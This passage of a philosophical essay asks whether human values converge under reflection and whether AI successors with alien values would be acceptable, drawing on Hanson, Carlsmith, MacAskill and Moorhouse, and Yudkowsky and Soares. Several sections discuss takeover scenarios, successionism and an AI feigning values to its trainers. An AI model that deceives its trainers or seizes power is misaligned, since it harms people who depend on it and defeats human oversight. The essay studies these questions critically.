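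Huemer would object that so many separate issues are unlikely to move in the same direction by coincidence. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the issues were linked. Campaigners against slavery, racism and the subjection of women borrowed each other's language of rights, and the American Revolution set a precedent for the French one. Countries also went through the same events. UN members negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with the Second World War fresh in their minds, so they hardly reached agreement independently.

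Hopster also thinks people can extend their moral concern without perceiving any new moral truth, because they dislike being inconsistent. In an example he quotes, a dog owner who condemns dog fighting has to explain why she eats meat from factory farms. If she can't find a relevant difference, she will probably change her mind about one of the two practices. But deciding which cases are alike is itself a moral judgement, and a person can also become consistent by caring about fewer beings. Hopster accepts both points, so he needs history to explain why people usually resolved the inconsistency by including more people.

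Hopster notes that reform has depended more on excluded groups demanding their due than on small circles of moral experts. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a limit to this process, because chickens, for example, cannot strike or march. Even if moral progress so far has been real, the process behind it may not extend to beings who can't speak for themselves.

Hopster and Huemer disagree mainly about whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. This dispute matters less for reflected values than one might expect. If people everywhere would give up slavery once they saw clearly that slaves are like themselves, reflection would lead them to the same view whether or not moral truths exist. The possibility that societies agreed only because of trade, conquest or imitation is more damaging to the case that reflection makes them converge.

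MacAskill and Moorhouse add a reason to distrust any story of moral progress. The values by which we judge history are its latest product, so it is trivial that history has moved towards them. Any other generation would notice that history had moved towards its own values. *The Narrowing Circle* (Gwern, 2012) quotes the Christian bishop Eusebius, who wrote in the early fourth century that the pagan oracles had fallen silent soon after Christ's coming. Eusebius also credited the Gospel with ending human sacrifice. He could have made an argument much like Huemer's, with Christianity in place of liberalism.

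### Forty years of survey data

The general pattern in the World Values Survey, which has covered over a hundred countries since 1981, gives some support to the economic explanation. As societies industrialise, they tend to move from "traditional" values, which stress religion and parental authority, to "secular-rational" ones. As they grow richer and more people work in offices than in factories, they tend to move from "survival" values, which stress security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance and personal choice.

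Yet countries have also moved further apart. Robin Hanson's *World Value Drift* describes an analysis of 40 questions in 76 countries surveyed more than once between 1981 and 2022. The spread between countries' average answers grew on 27 of the 40 questions, and it grew most on those about personal freedom and obedience. It rose by 141 percent on how justifiable people thought homosexuality was and by 61 percent on views of euthanasia.

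Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between the first and latest surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

In other cases, societies moved the same way at different speeds. Canada and Hong Kong both had incomes of about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74, while Hong Kong's rose from 0.29 to 0.44, so the gap grew by half. Hong Kong might be following Canada slowly, or it might settle somewhere else.

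These figures count against a simple version of the economic explanation, in which any country that gets rich adopts Western values. Richer countries did have more distinctive values overall, but the link held in Europe and not in Asia or Africa. Neighbouring countries came to resemble each other more, as did countries with similar religions. Pressure to conform may therefore work mostly within regions.

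The divergence can be reconciled with Huemer's argument, because his evidence is mostly about laws and killings, while the questions that diverged most concern sex, death and family life. Countries could agree that nobody should own slaves and still disagree more and more about euthanasia. Governments also have reasons, which their citizens may not share, to agree in public. For example, most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago.

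Forty years is also a short time, and the set of countries surveyed changed from one wave to the next. Among 33 countries with data for each of three decades, values diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s but not detectably afterwards. The World Values Survey scheduled an eighth wave for 2024 to 2026, which should help show whether the divergence has stopped.

### Norms found in sixty societies

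Societies that disagree about divorce may still share many other values. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour. The researchers searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, chosen to represent all regions of the world, and collected 3,460 relevant paragraphs. They recorded each time a paragraph presented one of these behaviours as morally good or bad.

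"Is It Good to Cooperate?", a 2019 study of ethnographic records from 60 societies, found 962 moral judgments of cooperative behaviour, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where people could admire someone who stole openly because it showed he was not afraid of the owner. In seven other paragraphs about Chuuk, respecting property was considered good.

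| Behaviour | Societies, out of 60, with recorded approval |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 9 |

The number for fairness is probably low because the definition was strict. Many of the paragraphs praised sharing, but few said that it had settled a dispute. The definition of approval was looser, and counted any paragraph that so much as mentioned "property rights" or "family loyalty", so some of the agreement may come from the anthropologists' choice of words. Still, if any of the 60 societies had generally despised courage or thought it wicked to help a brother, an anthropologist would probably have recorded it.

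The seven norms also leave room for enormous disagreement. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked them differently, some putting family before the group and others the group before family. Societies also differed over who could own what, and some allowed slavery. Aristotle and John C. Calhoun, who both defended slavery, could have endorsed all seven norms. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objects that morality covers more than cooperation. He thinks that people everywhere also care about sex and the treatment of the dead. The surveys found that countries' views on sex, at least, were moving apart.

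These findings suggest that human values cover a small part of the range of possible values. Isaiah Berlin's view that an imaginative person could understand any human values looks fairly plausible. A traveller among the 60 societies would meet many rules she hated, but probably none that seemed as pointless to her as making paperclips. Still, people who share all seven norms can rank them so differently that they go to war. The shared norms are also weak evidence of which values people would reach through reflection, because they probably come from evolution and common problems rather than long thought.

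### Beings and values that lost standing

Huemer finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism. Peter Singer and others have described moral history as an expanding circle, which takes in first the family, then the nation, then all humanity and finally animals. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that the circle has also shrunk, leaving out beings that people used to care about.

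The gods are the largest group to fall outside the circle of moral concern. Greek cities consulted oracles about matters of state. If a messenger reported that he had met the god Pan on the road and that Pan felt neglected, his city could listen respectfully and make amends. Few governments today would do that, even where most voters are religious.

C. S. Lewis's remark about witches seems to answer this example, since nobody has wronged Pan if Pan does not exist. Gwern replies that this answer makes the expanding circle impossible to refute, because its defenders count the beings they added and declare the ones they dropped imaginary. The defenders may well be right about Pan, but they would then need to count many of the additions as factual corrections too, including those that came from learning that slaves reason as well as their masters.

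The dead are a harder case because everyone agrees that they existed. People in ancient Greece, Rome and China organised marriage and property around duties to their ancestors. Many people today cannot name their great-grandparents, laws often limit how long the dead can control their property, and Europeans once ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint. Plenty of people who expect no afterlife still think it wrong to break a promise to a dying friend, while others might say that the dead can't be harmed, and it's hard to imagine an experiment that would settle who is right.

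Other attitudes have gone back and forth. According to Gwern, some northern European peoples used little judicial torture before Roman rule, a great deal under it, and little again after Rome fell. States later revived Roman law and torture with it, then abandoned torture again. Abortion has been normal, then forbidden, then permitted again. If people were steadily discovering moral truths, they would have had to forget some of them for centuries.

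A visitor from 1700 might also think that we had degenerated in ways that have nothing to do with the supernatural. He might ask why we hardly ever see our second cousins but know so much about actors' marriages. He might find it shameful that we let courts and officials deal with insults that a free man should answer himself. We could explain that our system is fairer and kills fewer people, and he could accept that but still think it had made us spineless.

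By his own standards he would be right. Slavery is different, because most of its defenders could have admitted that a slave would usually be better off free, if they had looked at the facts honestly. There is no comparable fact to admit about how to balance pride against humility, or honesty against tact. Societies strike these balances differently, and changes in them look more like drift than progress. Better information might still lead the visitor to judge us less harshly. Strong family loyalty often brings nepotism, for instance, so he might decide that we had to lose some of what we lost to get honest government. But he might also decide that honest government wasn't worth the loss.

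Some modern moral theories also make recent history look worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a utilitarian who thinks that adding happy people makes the world better. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the country would now have more than a billion people. She therefore sees the move to smaller families as an enormous loss, though hardly anyone regrets it.

### Random walks and short records

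People with very different outlooks now agree about much, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is weak evidence about where reflection would take them, partly because people have reflected so little. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way each walks, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

In a simple model, the values of two societies start at the same point on a line. At each step, each society moves a random distance along the line, independently of the other, with mean zero and variance one. After *n* steps, the gap between them has a variance of 2*n*, so its typical (root-mean-square) size is √(2*n*).

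Now suppose that something, such as human nature or a moral truth, pulls both societies back towards the starting point. Before every step, each keeps only 90 percent of its distance from that point. The variance of the gap is then 2(1 − 0.81ⁿ)/0.19, which soon levels off.

| Steps | Typical gap with no pull | Typical gap with a pull |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 3.2 |
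| 1,000 | 44.7 | 3.2 |

The two cases look completely different after a thousand steps but almost the same after three. The gap between any one pair of societies can easily be twice or half the typical size, so nobody could tell the cases apart after three steps. The model does not fix the length of a step. If a step is a generation, the World Values Survey has covered fewer than two, and the two centuries in which Huemer sees the fastest progress contain about eight.

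In the model, wandering can also look like progress in hindsight. With no pull, the typical distance between a society's present value and its value *k* steps ago is √*k*, which is 10 for a hundred steps, 5 for twenty-five and 2 for four. Someone looking back will therefore usually see her society moving closer to what she believes, even though nothing was guiding it. Huemer's best reply is that many issues in many countries moved together, which independent random walks would hardly ever do. But if the issues and countries influenced each other, as Hopster argues, they resemble a single random walk more than hundreds of independent ones.

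A pull does not guarantee agreement either. If different forces pull the two societies towards points ten units apart, the typical gap settles at about 10.5. The two could then disagree for ever, even if each had stable values that it had thought about carefully.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of divergence is likely if no moral view is objectively correct. People would have to decide how far to trust their intuitions against simple theories, and how far from their present views they would follow an argument. Different choices would lead them to different moral views. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters might disagree about which experiences are best. Nearly everyone now wants health and wealth, but that gives little reason to expect convergence, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who wants people to feel bliss and someone who wants them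 to get what they prefer can both support hospitals today, but they would want different things done once they had the means to pursue exactly what each of them values.

If there is an objective moral truth, as Huemer believes, societies have a better chance of reaching the same beliefs. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the correct view to strike most people as "very weird and even alien", so people might accept it without wanting to act on it, or prefer not to learn what it is. People may also lack the time and understanding to follow a sound argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

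## Whether the comparison with AI holds

In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues that most reasons for fearing what AIs will value are also reasons for fearing what future humans will value. A Sumerian priest could not have judged our views on online privacy, and people today may be no better placed to judge the values of the distant future. Hanson thinks this would be true even if nobody built advanced AI.

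### Hanson's argument

Hanson makes three assumptions. Culture can shape people in very different ways, as anthropologists have shown. Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy. And technological and economic change will probably become more than fifty times faster in the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and habits very different from ours. They would be "unaligned", AI researchers' word for an AI that does not want what people hoped it would. Some of them may live alongside us and be more powerful than us.

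Hanson thinks a fiftyfold speed-up has happened before. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases three debates between Hanson and his critics. In one of them, Hanson says that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the late Stone Age and every thousand years a few centuries ago, and that it now doubles every fifteen years. Those figures imply that growth sped up by a factor of 250 and then by a factor of about 67.

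People are most frightened by a "foom", in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, takes over the world and kills everyone. Hanson sees three differences between a foom and the ordinary future. The new minds are made of metal instead of flesh, which he doubts can matter much. They change much faster, which he finds implausible. And a single ruler is less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. Without a foom, older people could hope to retire on their investments, though he admits that even this would be unreliable if each decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years does now.

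History partly supports Hanson. Values have moved a long way, and economic growth does not push them all in one direction, since Canada and Hong Kong grew rich at the same time while their views on homosexuality moved apart. But values have so far changed only within limits, because the same few norms of cooperation appear in societies all over the world. Hanson also describes an aligned being as one that always does exactly what we would have wanted, even when we are not there, which is a standard no child has ever met. Our descendants will therefore almost certainly be unaligned in his sense, but we can infer little from this about whether they will be cruel or merely different.

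### From strange descendants to strange machines

Hanson's comparison suggests a stronger inference:

1. Our own reflected values would be alien to us as we are now.
2. Our ancestors would have found our world alien too, and we do not think it bad for that reason.
3. So alien values do not by themselves disqualify an AI successor.

The first premise is plausible if "alien" means unforeseen or condemned at first sight. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would no longer see any justification for putting your partner's interests above a stranger's, and would spend the money differently. Many people would presumably buy the present anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people often see their idealised self as "an undesirably alien creature".

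Our reflected values might also be very hard for us to understand. Joe Carlsmith told Patel that even good futures will be quite weird. A visitor might find nothing but computers, discover that they were running living creatures, and still not know what standards to judge them by. Carlsmith compares this to seeing a future civilisation's answer to a hard mathematical problem. It matters whether the answer is right, even if the visitor cannot tell. The inhabitants, though, could presumably see the point of their own values.

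Our reflected values cannot be ones that we would reject after reflection, at least if reflection has a single end point. The paperclip machine's values are alien in this stronger sense, because we would still reject them after reflection. So the argument works only if "alien" keeps its milder meaning throughout, and then it shows only that nobody should reject an AI's values merely because they are surprising or disgusting at first. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't address most people's fear of a paperclip machine, since few of them fear it for being surprising.

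### Whether the Greeks would be glad

The second premise is appealing in large part because we like having our own values. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not hold later generations to Greek values. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), replies that this gladness proves nothing, because almost any being is glad that the process that made it did not make someone with different values instead. If people accidentally filled the future with creatures who wanted to maximise suffering, those creatures would also be glad that nobody had interfered.

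He suggests asking whether the Greeks would be glad, after reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. One traditional answer is yes. On this view, if someone explained to Aristotle, who defended slavery, why no one is by nature another person's property, he would come to agree. Had he prevented abolition, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. If so, the Greeks' reflected values were not alien to ours in the relevant sense, and their example gives us no reason to welcome an AI whose values we would still reject after thinking them over.

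Hanson cannot easily give that answer, because he denies that reasoning did much to change values. Suppose, then, that the Greeks would still be horrified by us after full reflection. Carlsmith argues that if we follow their example and leave the future alone, we should expect to be horrified on reflection by our own descendants. Someone who cares how the future goes would conclude that people should guard it more closely, against drift in human values as well as AI.

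This dilemma is hard to escape, but the answer need not be the same for every value. In one of the debates Lantz retells, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says an average ancient Greek, after a temporary shock, would see a lot of good in our world and would on reflection endorse the end of slavery. Hanson answers that the Greek would still be bothered that we no longer worship his gods or honour our family lines, and that we talk back to our elders, indulge ourselves, sleep around and put romance above duty to our families. Mowshowitz replies that the Greeks worshipped Apollo largely for practical reasons and would stop once they saw that it did no good. Hanson says most people don't see their attitudes to marriage, war and death as practical, even if those attitudes once served some purpose.

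Mowshowitz is probably right about slavery, because Aristotle's defence of it relied heavily on false beliefs about slaves. Hanson has the better case on family and honour, where the visitor could know every relevant fact and still think we had lost something. In the third debate, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that Plato would be disoriented at first but might find the modern world ordinary after a decade. That may be so, but people can get used to something without approving of it.

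Carlsmith thinks his dilemma leaves open how much control people should seek. In his view, people can guard the future and still leave room for changes in values that they would endorse after reflection. He also thinks they can do this without brainwashing anyone. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts it towards a button that will instead create Bill, who believes in moral duties. Diverting the boulder does not brainwash Sally, because she never exists. AI developers, however, change a mind by training it, and Carlsmith thinks this raises much more serious worries about brainwashing. He remains uncomfortable with controlling what others will value, whether they are humans or AIs.

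### Hanson's best answer

Hanson could accept that the Greeks would have been horrified and still deny that they should have tried to stop us. He has offered several reasons, some stronger than others.

*AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an August 2023 essay in Quillette, argues from evolution that AIs are our descendants. It says that culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has for at least ten thousand years, and that AIs will carry our culture. It argues that fighting them is an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones. The essay compares people who want to hold AI back to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because people in space would eventually outnumber those who stayed.

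As Aaronson objects, we can't learn from evolution which loyalties we ought to have. It explains why some creatures spread, and a creature can spread without being good. If a Greek learned that his descendants would be numerous and vicious, their numbers would give him no reason to feel better about them.

Hanson also doubts that people know what they want to preserve. Someone might not mind losing a particular song as long as people still liked hip hop, or losing hip hop as long as they still liked music. They might accept losing music too if people enjoyed something else that was complex, difficult and expressive. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. This is a good reason to be modest about which details matter, but a person can be unsure whether music is essential and still be quite sure that a universe of paperclips would lack whatever is essential.

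Hanson's best answer is that to stop values from drifting, people would have to prevent change everywhere, because places that allowed it would outcompete places that did not. That would take some form of world government, which humanity has never tried and which could go terribly wrong. Such a government would probably have to forbid settlement of other stars, since distant colonies would be impossible to supervise, and Hanson expects a civilisation that stayed at home to decay slowly. He asks what would have happened if people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like, or had thought about computers for twenty years before building any. He suspects they would have learned very little.

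A Greek government powerful enough to prevent the changes Aristotle would have hated on reflection could also have prevented the ones he would have come to welcome, because nobody could have told them apart in advance. This is a serious argument against trying to control the future, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusion that horrifying values are no objection to our successors. If we should allow such successors only because the alternative would be worse, their values still count against them but are outweighed.

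Hanson, too, would not accept just any values in AIs. When Mowshowitz asks what would make him regret AI, he says that he finds such judgements very hard, but that vast uniformity would disappoint him. Mostly, though, he makes a different prediction about which values AIs will have. He calls the paperclip machine a cartoonish extreme because he cannot imagine an evolutionary process that would favour it. More recently he has also worried about human culture, and on Overcoming Bias he says he is a bit more optimistic about solving "cultural drift" if human-level AI arrives before our civilisation falls.

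### Whether AIs would inherit our values

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that the way developers train an AI gives little indication of what it will want once it is powerful. Few people could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or use contraception. They add that very few possible minds would value anything we could recognise as good. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that these arguments "prove way too much". He argues that cultural selection also changes future humans in ways nobody can predict, so the same reasoning would show that our great-grandchildren will be joyless and murderous.

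An unsigned commenter on the Overcoming Bias post compares values to an engine. Most arrangements of iron are not engines. An engineer who understands the design can change it without ruining it, but if random changes to the blueprint accumulate, the engine will fail. On this view, good things survive because beings who care about them deliberately make more beings who care about them.

The engine comparison explains why parents are safer than chance, but human cultures have kept working despite a good deal of random tinkering. Something other than careful design must therefore have kept human values within bounds, and the obvious candidate is our biology. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggests to Hanson that being a particular kind of biological creature limits what humans can value, and he answers that humans are highly plastic. But if human nature does keep cultures from drifting too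 far, an AI might have nothing equivalent.

*Human Values Are Contingent* explains how kindness might depend on our biology. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that we wince when we see someone drop a rock on their toe because our ancestors needed to predict the friends and enemies in their own groups. They suggest that the easiest way to do this was to use their own brains as a model and imagine being the other person, and that this came to affect their own feelings. An AI has no toes and does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself, and it could predict that the rock hurts without minding.

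They think even intelligent aliens might lack our kind of sympathy. A species that was good at mathematics before it lived in large groups might evolve loyalty that depended precisely on relatedness, strong toward those who shared half its inheritance and weaker toward those who shared an eighth. It might never develop a general goodwill that could extend to strangers. They say they would be saddened but not shocked if only one percent of alien species cared about beings like us.

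For the same reason, they doubt that people could make an AI kind by raising it like a child. Human culture had its effects because it acted on human brains, and a different kind of mind would have reacted differently at every step. They admit that their story about wincing is a simplified guess, and nobody can rerun evolution to check it. Still, it shows a real gap in the historical comparison, since every change from Aristotle to the present happened in people who already winced.

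Hanson thinks AIs will inherit much of this anyway. Companies want products that fit into human jobs and households, so they train AIs to act as though they shared our values. He compares this to raising children, whom parents and schools press to behave as if they cared about certain things until eventually they do. He lists awe, laughter, love, friendship, law, democracy and liberty among the tendencies people are already passing on. AIs that help build later AIs will pass them on again. One contributor to *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* points out that his argument is about AIs that start out somewhat human-like and keep many aspects of us even after they become very strange.

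This argument has some merit, because a language model learns from an enormous record of human argument, including Gregory's sermon and Bentham's footnote, and so starts much closer to us than an alien or a randomly chosen mind would. A passage by Maarten Boudry, which a commenter on Hanson's review quotes, compares AI development with dog breeding. Wild animals compete under blind selection, but breeders decide which dogs have puppies and have made most dogs meek and friendly.

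In the same discussion, Falk Lieder argues that our taste for ice cream was predictable. Evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things such as sugar, and ice cream, which was new to the environment, set them off. If such failures follow a pattern, developers could look for similar ones in AIs and prevent them. Erich Grunewald objects that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way.

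Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the human economy will have human values. He told Patel that training can make a model say almost anything its developers want to hear, so what it says is poor evidence of the criteria it would use to choose between plans. In his analogy, you wake up to find Nazi children training you to be a good Nazi, and you could learn and recite their rules perfectly while hating them. Patel replied that an AI is more like a toddler in their care, who knows nothing at first and might well grow up to be a Nazi. Carlsmith accepted that this could happen, and said much of the hope lies in shaping an AI's values before it is clever enough to deceive its trainers.

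The disagreement is therefore about how training works, and the history of slavery or sexuality cannot settle it. A child who only repeats her parents' morals may look the same for years as one who believes them, but both have human needs and feelings to build on. It is unclear whether an AI that learned the same morals from the same books would hold them much less deeply.

### Gradual change and replacement by force

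Past changes in values also happened slowly. In his debate with Hanson, Aaronson says people would accept a change of one percent per generation, even if it eventually led somewhere very different, but would not accept a sudden takeover. But if each generation kept 99 percent of its parents' values, only about 37 percent of the original values would remain after a hundred generations, roughly the time between Aristotle and us.

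Successionists are people who would welcome the replacement of humanity by AI. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects that view but accepts an extremely gradual improvement of humanity, as long as each generation endorses the next. But the first generation might still not endorse the last. A woman may approve of her daughter, who approves of her own son, and still disapprove of her grandson.

Gradual change is valuable mainly because it gives people time to object. Woolman could visit slaveholders and argue with them, and parents who learned that their son was gay could still have decades to think about it. Older people influenced the young and sometimes learned from them. Hanson expects AI to change gradually too, with each version differing only a little from the last. He also doubts that the speed of change in calendar time matters, as long as the creatures who matter most experience events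 at a normal rate. But if those creatures are fast AIs, humans may have no time to take part. When Hanson says that change will not outrun our ability to adapt, Mowshowitz asks who "we" are, and Hanson answers that "we" are whoever dominates the economy.

Human descendants whose values have changed also do not typically have both the power and the desire to wipe out their ancestors, according to *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. If they did, people would probably have tried much harder to control what their children valued. Hanson thinks law does more than shared values to keep people safe. He says someone moving to a foreign country should ask whether its courts protect property, not whether the inhabitants share her tastes. Aaronson replies that a Jewish family considering a move back to Europe in the 1930s would have been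 unwise to look only at the laws then in force.

It would be wrong for a successor to kill us whether or not its values were strange. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines an advanced alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious and have hopes and dreams, but Alexander would still want humanity to defeat them, because they would be violating our rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept AIs that replaced us without force.

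An AI with very unfamiliar values could perhaps meet that condition. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety depends mostly on whether an AI refuses to seize power or break the rules when it has the chance. An AI could refuse reliably because of concepts and drives that are nothing like ours. That supports the idea that strangeness alone should not count against an AI, at least while humans still hold enough power to matter. If AIs take over the power to shape the future, people also have to ask what the AIs will do with it.

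The traits Alexander would want in a successor include consciousness, distinct individuals, art, and curiosity that does more than serve a fixed goal. He does not require any of these to take a familiar form. A future civilisation's art might mean as little to us as *Ulysses* would to a caveman, and still be beautiful in its own way.

Consciousness is the one item on his list that was never in doubt in past moral change. A Greek might have despised us, but he would have known that we could feel pain and enjoy a meal. Grace tells Hanson that a world in which something without experiences increases a number in a ledger would contain nothing she cares about. Hanson suggests that customers who care about this would pay a little more for AIs with an "experience module", but Grace suspects they might prefer servants with no experiences. Hanson adds that nobody will ever have physical proof of consciousness.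 If he is right, people could hand the future to a civilisation that talked movingly about its feelings but had none, which would be a far greater loss than any historical change in values.

### Whether humans would agree after reflection

So far the comparison has assumed that human reflection stays within fairly narrow limits. Carlsmith questions this in a second essay, *An even deeper atheism* (2024). It examines Yudkowsky's view that value is "fragile", meaning that a future shaped by almost the right values could still be worth nothing. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a future repeats one perfect experience for ever because its makers forgot to value novelty.

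The argument is roughly that two sets of values can rank all the familiar options in nearly the same order, while their rankings of unfamiliar options may have little to do with each other. A very powerful agent searches an enormous range of possible worlds, including unfamiliar ones, and picks the one that scores highest by its own values. So the best possible world by one set of values may look like a random arrangement of matter to someone who holds the other. People who make this argument usually apply it to humans and AIs, but its premises aren't specific to AIs.

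How much damage a small difference in values does depends on how each person's values combine. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a hundred hours to fill with pleasure or achievement. Ann gives each hour of pleasure 11 points and each hour of achievement 10, and Ben does the reverse. Ann's ideal is a hundred hours of pleasure. Ben gives that 1,000 points, only about 9 percent less than the 1,100 he gives his own ideal, a hundred hours of achievement. But suppose Ben thinks a good life needs both, and so multiplies the hours of pleasure by the hours of achievement. His ideal is then an even mixture, which scores 2,500, and Ann's ideal scores zero.

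Yudkowsky seems to think many human values combine in Ben's second way. If so, many humans have reason to fear each other's values. Carlsmith has friends who would happily repeat a blissful experience forever, or live in a machine that simulated a wonderful life. If they would still want this after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards they are in effect paperclip maximizers. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups read the same blogs and support many of the same charities, but with unlimited power one might fill the universe with bliss while the other might remove all life from it.

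Carlsmith calls the claim that reflection would make human values converge a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has defended properly. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to be messes of conflicting drives, whose final values will depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith points out that human minds are like that too. Many people also care most about themselves and their own families, and more reflection by Bob and Sally would not by itself make Sally share Bob's wish for Bob to flourish.

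Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. They expect better knowledge to settle some disputes, as when legislators with very different politics agreed to restrict leaded petrol once it was clear that lead damaged children's brains. But they do not expect perfect agreement even with perfect knowledge. They add that such disagreement does not make the danger from AI meaningless, because a large majority of people would agree that AI should not kill everyone.

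MacAskill and Moorhouse think technology will separate people further. Some might remain ordinary humans, others might enhance their bodies, and others might upload their minds to computers and redesign themselves in many different ways. People who began with almost the same views would then reflect with different kinds of brain. Better technology would also deepen the disagreement between people who value bliss and people who value satisfied preferences, since a life engineered for the most intense pleasure might leave hardly any preferences to satisfy.

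If all this is right, human values could change more than history suggests, because history covers only a short, early stretch of change in people with similar bodies and limited power over their own minds. Some branches of humanity might end up with values that others would still reject after reflection. That would weaken the case for treating AIs as a uniquely alien threat, but it would not make their values any more acceptable, and someone who would not trust another human with absolute power would have no reason to trust an AI with it.

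Carlsmith says that the fragility argument, taken to its limit, would make each person regard everyone else as a paperclip machine, and eventually her own future self too, since reading a book might change her values slightly. He thinks many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and that people live together tolerably now because nobody has absolute power. A comment on his essay argues that ordinary population growth also fills the world with people who do not share our exact values, yet few of us regard it as a disaster.

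A balance of power would not be enough by itself. Carlsmith observes that a varied ecosystem of AIs, some maximising staples and others thumbtacks, might be little better than a single paperclip maximiser, and asks whether the humans in it would still be alive. He thinks good values need enough power behind them to be protected, but not enough to control everything.

### Reflection with the help of AI

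Advanced AI could also test where reflection leads, which no historian can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine each person running billions of simulated reflections, each following her through millions of years of thought from a different starting point. She would have definite reflected values if nearly all the simulations ended with similar values, but if their values varied widely, she would learn that small accidents had decided the outcome. Similar simulations for different people could show whether humanity's values converge. AI could also correct factual mistakes, and errors in reasoning that people would recognise once someone pointed them out.

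Even with AI help, people would still have to choose how to reflect, including how far to trust intuition over theory. They might also pick AI advisers the way politicians pick human ones, favoring those who already share their outlook and asking only how to put it into practice. An environmentalist or a devout believer could then reflect for a million simulated years without ever questioning their most important belief.

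One of the main ways past societies discovered their moral mistakes was by hearing from the people they mistreated. Enslaved people revolted, and gay people told their families who they were. A further danger with AI is that this could be missing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers could design digital minds that never complained, and even enjoyed a kind of servitude that might still be wrong.

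The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The blogger would do this only after the AIs were aligned, coherent and well tested, and thinks it would be much better than locking in today's values.

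This proposal has an advantage over Hanson's because the AI's values would change through argument rather than competition. If the AI reasoned by standards that people accept, they would have some reason to take even its strangest conclusions seriously. But they might be unable to follow its arguments in the time they have. The AI could tell them that they would agree if they understood, whether it had reasoned well or gone badly wrong.
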